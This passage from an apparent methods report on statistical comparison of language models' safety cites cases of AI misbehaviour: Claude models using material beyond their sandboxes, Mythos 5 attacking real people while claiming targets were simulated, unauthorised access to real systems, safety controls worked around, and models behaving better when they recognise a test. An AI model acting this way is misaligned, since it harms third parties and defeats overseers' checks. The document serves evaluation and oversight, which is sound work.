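The margin needs care, because a margin in percentage points can hide a large change in a rare event. With a margin of 1 point, a model that fails 1.05% of the time would count as no less safe than one that fails 0.1% of the time, although it fails ten times as often. A ratio avoids this. If both models really fail at rate p, and the tester wants to rule out a relative increase of r (so that r = 1 means a doubling), the number of independent trials per model for 80% power is about

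n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × (1 − p)/(r²p) ≈ 12.4 × (1 − p)/(r²p)

| True failure rate of both models | Trials per model to rule out a doubling | Trials per model to rule out a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 450 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 500,000 |

The middle column is only a rough guide, since it is based on about a dozen failures per model. Whether a doubling matters depends on how serious the failure is and how often people use the model. For a model that carries out 10 million tasks a day, a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% means 1,000 more failures a day.

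### When no failures appear

Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. Each failure that does occur raises the bound:

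| Failures observed | Upper 95% bound | Bound with 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.70% |

A very safe model can still fail a strict safety test by chance. If a developer has to show a failure rate below 0.3% and runs 1,000 trials, a single failure means missing the target. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has no failures in that many trials only 37% of the time. With about 3,050 trials, the developer can allow four failures and still rule out a rate of 0.3%, and the same model passes 81% of the time.

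Two models may differ in safety even if neither fails in 1,000 trials. One may have a true failure rate of 0.25% and the other a rate hundreds of times lower. The tester can conclude only that both rates are probably below 0.3%.

### Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic published a comparison in November 2026 that contains both a near-tie and a large gap. Its agents worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a model can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

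For two separate samples, the number of scenarios per model needed to detect a difference with 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the formula gives about 120,000 scenarios, some 67 times as many as Anthropic ran. For 3.1% and 39%, it gives about 16. The formula is unreliable for numbers this small, but a few dozen scenarios would be ample. If both models face the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis reduces the 120,000 by half, to about 61,000.

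Few people would pay for 61,000 scenarios to settle a difference of 0.2 points. It is more useful to ask how much worse than Opus 5.5 Mythos 5.2 could be. If the 1,800 scenarios are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.59 points, and the one-sided 95% bound is

−0.2 + 1.645 × 0.59 ≈ 0.8 points

Mythos 5.2's failure rate could therefore be up to 0.8 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's, which is a relative increase of up to 27%. If Anthropic had chosen a margin of 1 percentage point beforehand, this result would support the claim that Mythos 5.2 is not worse by more than that margin, but it would not support the claim that Mythos 5.2 fails at most 10% more often. Supporting that second claim would take about 37,500 scenarios per model.

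The scenarios are probably not independent. Anthropic's Siren, a separate test of the same kind of behaviour, combines 26 sandbox environments with various tasks and pressures into more than 1,700 scenarios, or about 65 per environment. With an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.05, its design effect would be 4.2. If the 1,800-scenario test had a design effect of 4, the standard error would double and the bound would rise to 1.7 points, or about 70% more failures. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 looks clearly significant if the scenarios are independent, but it would no longer be clearly significant with this larger standard error. Mythos 5 would still be about 15 standard errors away.

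### What counts as a failure

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave models routine tasks with something helpful just outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the three behaviours the researchers distinguish: trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use, which Anthropic calls misaligned use, was only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misaligned-use rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

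A developer could thus report a failure rate of 30% or 1% for the same model on the same test, depending on what counts as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether the sandbox will hold should count every attempt to reach outside it, while misaligned use may matter more to someone checking whether the model follows its instructions. But a comparison is meaningful only if the tester chooses one definition in advance and applies it to both models.

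The instructions affect the measured rate about as much as the definition does. Faisal reports that naming the sandbox and listing six rules about its boundaries made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A model tested with clear rules will therefore look much safer than an equally safe one tested without them. For the same reason, none of these figures estimates how often the models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use.

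With clear rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, five of the six models showed no misaligned use. If the 1,700 scenarios were independent, the upper bound for each of those five would be 0.18%. If scenarios in the same environment always had the same outcome, there would be only 26 independent trials, one per environment, and the bound would be 11%. The right figure lies between these two, and a tester can narrow the range by reporting how failures in the earlier runs were spread over the environments.

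### Attack effort and repeated attempts

Safety testers often try to make a model misbehave and report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things.

Safety tests of two models often differ in how many attempts testers get. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 3% success rate per attempt has a 26% success rate when testers get ten attempts. It would appear less safe than a model with a 10% success rate per attempt that was tested with only one attempt.

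Testers cannot reliably fix such a comparison afterwards by converting one rate into the other. Suppose that two models both fail in 3% of single attempts. Model A always fails on the same 3% of requests and never on the others, while model B has a 3% chance of failing on any request. After 100 attempts at every request, A will have failed at least once on 3% of them and B on about 95%. Someone who makes one request faces the same risk with both models, but a persistent attacker would succeed far more often against B. Testers should give both models the same number of attempts and report the failure rates after one, ten and a hundred.

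Testers can make the same number of attempts against two models without putting equal effort into each. If they spent months collecting attacks that worked on the old model and then try them on the new one, the new model has an advantage because nobody selected the attacks for their effect on it. The developer may also have trained the new model to resist those attacks. In a fairer test, separate teams of similar skill get the same time and budget to attack each model. Teams still differ, so with only one team per model, testers cannot tell whether a higher attack success rate comes from a weaker model or a stronger team.

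### Refusals and missing answers

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. If refusals count as safe, the tester also has to measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, or a less useful model will look like a safer one. A non-inferiority test for safety then needs a limit on the increase in refusals of harmless requests, as well as the limit on the increase in harmful answers.

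Unanswered questions raise a similar problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan placed 100 examples of harmful medical advice in the conversation before asking a small reasoning model 240 new medical questions. The model gave no harmful answer to the 194 questions it answered, but it reached its text limit before answering the other 46, which Kaplan reports separately. If the 194 answers are independent, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 1.5%. If all 46 missing answers had been harmful, the rate would have been 19%. That is an extreme assumption, but a tester who counts missing answers as safe makes the opposite extreme assumption without telling the reader.

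Refusals can complicate a claim of parity, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable is the same model as Mythos but has different safeguards, which block most requests in certain areas of cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2's safeguards stopped roughly 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the two sets of safeguards equally robust.

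New safeguards can block fewer requests without being weaker if the requests they stop blocking were harmless. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 450 from a similar sample. If those 450 include 50 dangerous requests, the new safeguards are more precise and no weaker. If they include only 25, about half of the dangerous requests that the old safeguards would have blocked now get through, even though the total number of blocks has fallen by the same 55%. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to send both versions a set of requests that experts have already judged dangerous. If the new version blocks all of 600 independent requests, its true miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.5%.

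### Judges that miss failures

Most safety tests produce too many answers for people to read, so a language model judges which ones are failures. When real failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the failures it catches. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. A model that fails 0.1% of the time will have 1.09% of its answers flagged, and about 92% of those flags will be wrong. A model that fails twice as often will have 1.18% of its answers flagged, which is only about 8% more.

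People can remove most false alarms by checking every flagged answer, which is practical because few answers are flagged. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find, and they bias the comparison if the judge misses a larger share of one model's failures. If models A and B both fail 3% of the time, but the judge catches 90% of A's failures and only 60% of B's because B's are subtler, B will appear to fail about a third less often.

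Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less in comparisons between a model and a modified version of itself, because errors that are the same for both versions cancel out. The argument holds for the direction of a change but not its size. Kaplan's judge recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so a true 10-point increase in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points, which would make non-inferiority easier to claim.

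Kaplan also cites Feng and colleagues (2026), who showed how to calibrate an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance. A simple version, with a tolerance of 1%, might go as follows.

1. People label a set of answers, and the tester checks the judge against them. The judge flags 180 of 200 failures (90%) and 5 of 1,000 safe answers (0.5%).
2. The tester calculates how many flags to expect from a model exactly at the tolerance: 0.90 × 1% + 0.005 × 99% ≈ 1.40%.
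3. The judge assesses 10,000 new answers and flags 105 of them, or 1.05%. That is 0.35 points below the threshold.
4. The tester divides this gap by its standard error and certifies the model only if the result exceeds 1.645.

If the tester treats the judge's error rates as known exactly, the standard error is 0.10 points and the model passes easily, at 3.4 standard errors. But the 0.5% false-alarm rate is based on only five false alarms. Allowing for the uncertainty in both error rates raises the standard error to 0.24 points, and the model fails, at 1.4 standard errors. Even judging an unlimited number of answers would raise the result only to about 1.55, so the model would still fail. Labelling 4,000 safe answers instead of 1,000 would raise it to about 2.3 if the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.5%. The labelled answers should come from the model under test because, as with preferences, a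 judge's error rates on one model may not apply to another.

### Failures that nobody finds

Real incidents can be so rare that even very large tests contain only a handful. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described a search of 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Showing with 80% power that another model gained such access half as often would take about 1.1 million independent runs per model, and more if runs against one organisation count as a single event.

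Anthropic also explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, in which the company later found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which identified only the same four incidents as serious.

When comparing models' failure rates, the denominator should include only runs in which the failure was possible. Otherwise a model can look safer merely because it spent more time on harmless tasks. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but it would be a mistake to report this as a failure rate of one in 120 million, because the search was deliberately broad and many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to cybersecurity. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by one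 partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without access.

Imperfect detection also weakens the rule of three. If a search catches only a share s of failures and finds none in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A search that catches half of all failures therefore needs twice as many runs to support the same claim. Testers can estimate s by hiding some known failures among the transcripts.

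### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and some models recognise tests more often than others. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's automated audits. Readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

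The effect could be large enough to reverse a close comparison. Suppose that both models recognised the sandbox test as often as they recognised the audits, and never failed when they did. All the failures would then come from the remaining scenarios, and the failure rates in those would be

Mythos 5.2: 3.1%/0.57 ≈ 5.4%

Opus 5.5: 3.3%/0.64 ≈ 5.2%

Under this assumption, Mythos 5.2 would be slightly less safe than Opus 5.5 when it did not suspect a test, although its overall rate is slightly lower. The assumption is extreme, and the audits were a different test, so this is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less safe. But it means that a statistical margin of 1 point covers only part of the uncertainty. Test awareness matters much less in the comparison with Mythos 5, because no plausible adjustment would close a gap between 3% and 39%.

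Testers should still count failures in which a model mentioned a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding these failures would also favour whichever model mentions simulations more often.

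### A model and its modified versions

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model after its safety tests and assume it is still as safe. Kaplan tested how well a behavioural test can check this assumption, using two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan then asked each version unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept resources that its task did not require, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice.

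Every version answered each question twice, which provided a check on the method. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so any difference between them was noise. On the questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

The result depended heavily on whether Qwen reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest.

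| Share of harmful advice in training | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A developer who tested the 75% version with reasoning on would have found it equivalent to the reference version within 3 points, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. Since some users switch reasoning off to save time and money, a developer who claims a version is "no less safe" has to name the setting, and should test every setting users can choose. Even the 3-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers and the interval does not include that variation.

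Averaging over different kinds of failure can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score did not change even though self-interest clearly worsened. A developer should therefore set a margin for each serious kind of failure and claim parity only if the model passes on all of them.

Harmless training can also make a model less safe. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct medical advice alone, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning fell 31 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the set had only 35 harmful requests, too few to detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. But the drops were large, and Kaplan cites earlier research that found the same effect.

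Published failure rates for such models are often below 1%, and small studies are nearly useless for comparing rates that low. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. When six paraphrases of one question were used in place of six different questions, the variance of a comparison was up to three times as high, which could raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies per model.

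### Parity in release decisions

Developers compare new models with released ones in system cards, the test reports published with a release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes many such comparisons. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding agents "at rates comparable to recent Claude models". In long conversations it did "about as well as Mythos 5", and in the automated audit it was a "slight regression" from Opus 5 but an improvement on Mythos 5. The summary gives no margin for "comparable" or "slight". Reporting a regression is more informative than calling every result comparable, but readers still need to know how large a regression would have delayed the release.

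Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the next system card. Mowshowitz agrees with most of Anthropic's risk decisions, including that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have led to the opposite decision. Without a stated cutoff, small increases in risk can add up over several releases, as in biocreep.

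Some of the most useful evidence comes from monitoring real work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. At a rate near 0.01%, ruling out a doubling takes about 120,000 independent completions per model. Most tests can't supply that many, but it is a small number for a busy company. But people may give the new model harder tasks or more permissions than the old one, so a difference in the rates may reflect how people use the models.

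Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, a new model does not need independent external evaluation for a particular risk if the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities. Another is that the developer knows of no other differences, such as in the models' tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

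This is sensible for a minor update, where repeating every test would be expensive and reveal little. But "margin of error" can mean either the largest harmless increase or the uncertainty in the measurement, and only the first is a suitable standard. If two models each answer about half the questions on a 200-question benchmark correctly, an unpaired comparison has an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way. A smaller benchmark has more uncertainty, so a developer who accepted any increase within that range could qualify more easily by using one.

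Guidance on testing does not yet settle such questions. According to the International Network's guide, Appendix 3 of the same chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. But the guide does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. Regulators could remove the ambiguity by stating the largest acceptable increase in percentage points. With a limit of 2 percentage points, two equally capable models that each get half the questions right would need a benchmark of about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of passing, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results.

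## A reporting standard for comparisons

Most researchers who publish new language model benchmarks do not report how uncertain the results are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists recorded each paper's choice of tasks, scoring method and support for its claims. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% drew any of their test items at random.

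These percentages are less exact than their decimals suggest, because when two specialists read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review included papers only through 2024 and may have missed tests that companies publish without peer review, so it does not show how well developers report their own comparisons.

### What official guidance covers

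Several government bodies published advice on reporting in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and cover only tests that a program or model scores. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, but its online list of releases contained no final version in early December.

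In its initial public draft of AI 800-2, NIST wants evaluators to analyse uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports all of this but recommends more attention to reliability. The Princeton researchers had run each task five times in a study of 14 models. They argued that when two models have the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably.

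A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the questions the benchmark could have included. Accuracy on all possible questions is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider range of questions.

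The same can happen with preferences. Suppose that A wins 54% of 1,000 votes on 100 prompts, with ten newly generated pairs of answers to each prompt and one vote on each pair. If differences between prompts account for 0.05 of a vote's variance of 0.25, the standard error is 1.4 points for those 100 prompts alone and 2.6 points if they are treated as a sample from a larger population. A's lead is then significant for the 100 prompts (p = 0.005) but not for the population (p = 0.13). A tester has to say whether the reported interval applies only to the prompts tested or to the population they were chosen to represent.

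The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July, applies to both human and automated tests. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The institute wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guide in the same month. The guide recommends running a power analysis where possible, checking model judges against human judgments, and recording every setting the evaluators tried and discarded. It also describes as best practice preregistration, in which a team writes down and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work with the model.

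However, the guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on when a developer may call two models equal. It also excludes red-team tests (attacks on safeguards) and propensity tests (how a model tends to behave), so developers have less official advice on many safety comparisons. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments on how to measure uplift, the extent to which a model helps people do a task. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.

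Arawjo objects that official calls for better statistics often don't recommend methods, and that existing recommendations tend to assume large benchmarks. Developers who compare two models on a few hundred prompts need more specific guidance.

### Items for every comparison

A developer who publishes a head-to-head comparison should report eleven things. The developer should explain any omission, as Bean and colleagues recommend for their own checklist.

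1. The claim and the equivalence margin, with the date on which the tester fixed them. A tester who has already seen the interval can always find a margin that fits it.
2. The exact version of each model, the company that served it, and the settings, including instructions, temperature, reasoning effort and length limits. Readers could otherwise mistake one version for another, as with Llama 4. Even the same version can vary, because, as the International Network warns, companies may serve one model with materially different capabilities.
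3. The source of the prompts, the method of selection, the number used and the number removed. The win rate describes only prompts of that kind, and removing a few can change the winner.
4. The judges, their instructions, whether they were blind, how the tester arranged the order of the answers, and how well the judges did in checks. Bean and colleagues also want a description of human raters' demographics, since preferences can differ between groups.
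5. The numbers of wins, losses and ties, and how the win rate treats ties. The same votes can give quite different win rates, depending on the treatment of ties.
6. A confidence interval on the difference between the models, and the unit of analysis. Treating several votes on one prompt as independent makes the interval too narrow.
7. The minimum detectable effect, calculated before the test. Readers need it to judge whether the test had a fair chance of finding a difference that matters to them.
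8. The win rate before and after adjustment for style, with the average length of each model's answers. Some readers care about style and others want to compare content.
9. Every model version, set of instructions and measure that the tester tried, and the rule for stopping. Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength.
10. The prompts, the answers and the individual verdicts, or as much of them as the tester can safely release. Other people can then reweight the categories, recalculate the interval and look for errors the judges missed.
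11. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and what connection they have with either developer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that readers need this to decide whether to ask for an independent test.

The sixth item specifies an interval on the difference because comparing two separate intervals can be misleading. In the Canadian institute's example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and another answers 87 correctly. The institute points out that the intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is right for 100 questions, since the p-value would be 0.125 even if the second model got every question right that the first did, plus four more. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the two intervals would still overlap slightly, but a paired analysis would give a p-value below 0.001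 if the models' results had a correlation of 0.5.

The ninth item raises the problem of how to divide prompts between adjusting a model's instructions and running the final test. Testers should not use the same prompts for both, because the instructions may then suit those prompts unusually well. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. A tester with 200 prompts who kept a quarter of them for the final test would have only 50, enough to detect a true win rate of about 70% but not one much lower. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. In a head-to-head comparison, it is usually better to adjust the instructions on 20 or 30 separate prompts and save the rest for the final test.

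### Further items for safety

Safety comparisons need all of the above and six more items.

- The effort behind the attacks on each model: the number of people, their skill, the time and budget they had, and whether the safeguards were on. A developer should also say if the attackers had practised on only one of the models, which would make the other look safer.
- The number of attempts at each request, with failure rates after one attempt and after many. A model that resists a single request may still give way to a persistent attacker.
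- Refusals of harmless requests, and missing answers, for each model. Otherwise a model can look safe because it does little. The Canadian institute warns that a model judge may miscount refusals systematically, so people should check a sample.
- The judge's errors on each model separately, both the failures it missed and its false alarms. A judge that misses more of one model's failures will make that model look safer.
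- An upper bound on the rate of each serious kind of failure, even if the test found none. A test without failures does not show that the true rate is zero.
- How often each model showed signs of recognising the test, and the failure rate with and without those signs. The International Network wants evaluators to report such remarks but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

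When some failures are much worse than others, a comparison should report their severity as well as their number. The Princeton University researchers contrast an answer in the wrong format with the deletion of a company's database. A simple accuracy score counts the two equally. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. They also consider transcripts essential for judging the safety of agents. On a customer-service benchmark, for example, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the final scores did not reveal.

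### Matching the wording to the evidence

In the following table, m is a margin the tester fixed in advance, and X and Y are distances from a 50% win rate. The intervals apply to particular prompts and judges, so each sentence also needs a phrase such as "on 500 customer emails, according to our staff".

| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval includes 50%, and nobody fixed a margin | "We detected no difference, and can exclude gaps above X points", where X is the distance from 50% to the farther end of the interval |
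| The 90% interval extends beyond both ends of the margin | "The test was too small to show whether the models are equivalent within m points" |
| The lower end of the 90% interval is above 50% − m, but the upper end is outside the margin | "A is not worse than B by more than m points" |
| The whole 90% interval lies inside the margin | "A and B are equivalent within m points" |
| The whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, and the 95% interval is entirely below 50% | "A is slightly worse than B, by less than m points" |
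| The 95% interval is entirely above 50% | "Judges preferred A, by between X and Y points" |
| A model had no failures in n independent safety trials | "We found no failures in n trials, and can exclude failure rates above 3/n" |
| The one-sided 95% bound on the increase in failures is below a limit fixed in advance | "A's failure rate is higher than B's by less than" the limit, in percentage points |

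No result in the table supports "on a par", "comparable" or "as good as" without a number. Developers can use those words in a summary if they add the number. For example, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's refusal rates as "comparable". Adding a phrase such as "within 2 points" would have made that description much more informative, if the data supported it.

### A completed report

In this invented example, a retailer uses model B to draft replies to customers' emails and wants to replace it with the cheaper model A. It compares the two on 200 emails.

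| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and margin | For first drafts, A and B are equivalent within 10 points. Managers fixed this on 2 March, before either model answered. They accept a fairly wide margin because staff edit every draft. |
| Models and settings | A, version of 12 February; B, version of 9 January; both from their developers' own services. Same instructions, default temperature, reasoning off, limit of 250 words. |
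| Prompts | 200 emails, drawn at random from last year's 31,000, with at most one per customer. Staff replaced four unreadable emails before the models answered. |
| Judges | Ten customer-service staff, each with 20 different emails and no model names. Order was random: A's win rate was 53% when its reply came first and 49% when it came second. In a pilot, staff chose the correct reply in 18 of 20 pairs with a planted error. |
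| Ties | 84 wins for A, 80 for B and 36 ties, each worth half a win |
| Result | A's win rate was 51.0%, with a 90% interval of 45.7% to 56.3% and a 95% interval of 44.7% to 57.3%. The unit of analysis is the email. |
| Minimum detectable effect | 8.9 points with 80% power, assuming 20% ties |
| Style | A's replies averaged 190 words and B's 160. At equal length, A's estimated win rate was 48.0%, with a 90% interval of 42.2% to 53.8%. |
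| Everything tried | Three sets of instructions, on 30 other emails; one version of each model; 200 votes, a number fixed in advance. Supervisors also counted replies with factual errors: nine from A and six from B. |
| Data | All 200 verdicts, with the order and length of the replies, and 40 emails that staff rewrote to remove personal details |
| Interests | The retailer ran and paid for the test. It is a customer of both developers. |
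| Items left out | The safety items, because the test did not measure safety |

Both 90% intervals, with and without the length adjustment, lie between 40% and 60%. The retailer may therefore write: "On 200 customer emails, our staff preferred A's drafts 51% of the time, counting ties as half (90% interval 45.7% to 56.3%). The models are equivalent within 10 points, the margin we set before the test."

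With a margin of 5 points, the same votes would have supported only the claim "A is not worse than B by more than 5 points", because the interval extends past 55%. Without a margin, the retailer could have written that it detected no difference and can rule out gaps above 7.3 points.

The 7.3 figure comes from the interval, not from the minimum detectable effect of 8.9 points, which developers could easily confuse with it. If A had won 55% of the votes, the result would still not have been significant and the minimum detectable effect would still have been 8.9 points. But the interval would have reached about 61%, so the retailer could have ruled out only gaps above 11 points. A test with 80% power will also miss a true gap of exactly 8.9 points one time in five.

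The claim of equivalence covers staff preferences but not factual errors. Assuming no email produced an error from both models, A's error rate was 1.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from 2.3 points lower to 5.3 points higher. A might therefore produce five more faulty drafts per hundred. Some of those could reach customers, since staff caught only 18 of 20 planted errors in the pilot. The managers should look at the nine faulty replies before they switch.

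Ten judges may also be too few to represent the whole department. If staff tastes differ greatly, the interval would be too narrow for a claim about all the staff. The retailer can check this by comparing the judges' win rates in the published verdicts. With 20 emails each, chance alone would typically spread those rates over about 30 points, so a range from 35% to 65% would be no cause for concern, but a range from 10% to 90% would suggest that tastes do differ greatly.

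### Cost, secrecy and speed

Most items in the report take little work, because the tester already knows the model version, the number of ties and who paid. Collecting enough votes and having people check the judges are expensive, but the standard sets no minimum for either. A developer with 50 votes can comply by publishing a wide interval and claiming little.

Running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, costs about five times as much as running it once. New prompts are usually a better use of the money for estimating a win rate. Repeated runs are worth paying for when consistency is part of the claim, for instance if a company wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision.

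The amount of detail should also depend on the stakes, and the Canadian institute wants disclosure in proportion to a system's risk and potential impact. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises French advice that evaluators with few resources should first decide which results would change a decision, begin with light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate, and state the limits of what they did. The International Network leaves open which of its practices these evaluators should prioritise.

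The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to the tenth item. Publishing test prompts risks contamination, and publishing successful attacks shows people how to misuse a model. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples, and share the details only with trusted bodies or the model's developer. To limit contamination, it also recommends keeping a large part of every test set private, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

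Testers can keep their prompts private and still publish a table listing each prompt's ID number and category, the order and lengths of the answers, and each judge's verdict. Readers can then recalculate the interval, reweight the categories and check for position bias. In a safety test, the categories may also need to stay private, because a high failure rate in one of them would show attackers what to try. But secrecy does not justify withholding the number of trials, the interval or the number of versions tested.

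Readers who cannot see the prompts have to trust whoever chose them. An independent body can reduce this problem by running the test itself. In July, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests developers' models in a closed environment, using the same hidden data and scoring for each model (NIST, 2026).

The third objection is that a developer may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. But a team can settle the claim, the margin, the prompts, the judges and the analysis plan while training continues, because none of them depends on the finished model. If it also drafts the report in advance, it only has to fill in the results. Standard forms would save more time, and Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) have drafted templates for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. If the votes have not been collected by the release date, the developer can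 release the model without a parity claim and add the comparison later.

A fixed plan may not cover the most interesting finding. Testers should be free to report unplanned findings as long as they label them as unplanned, and a second test on new prompts can confirm them.

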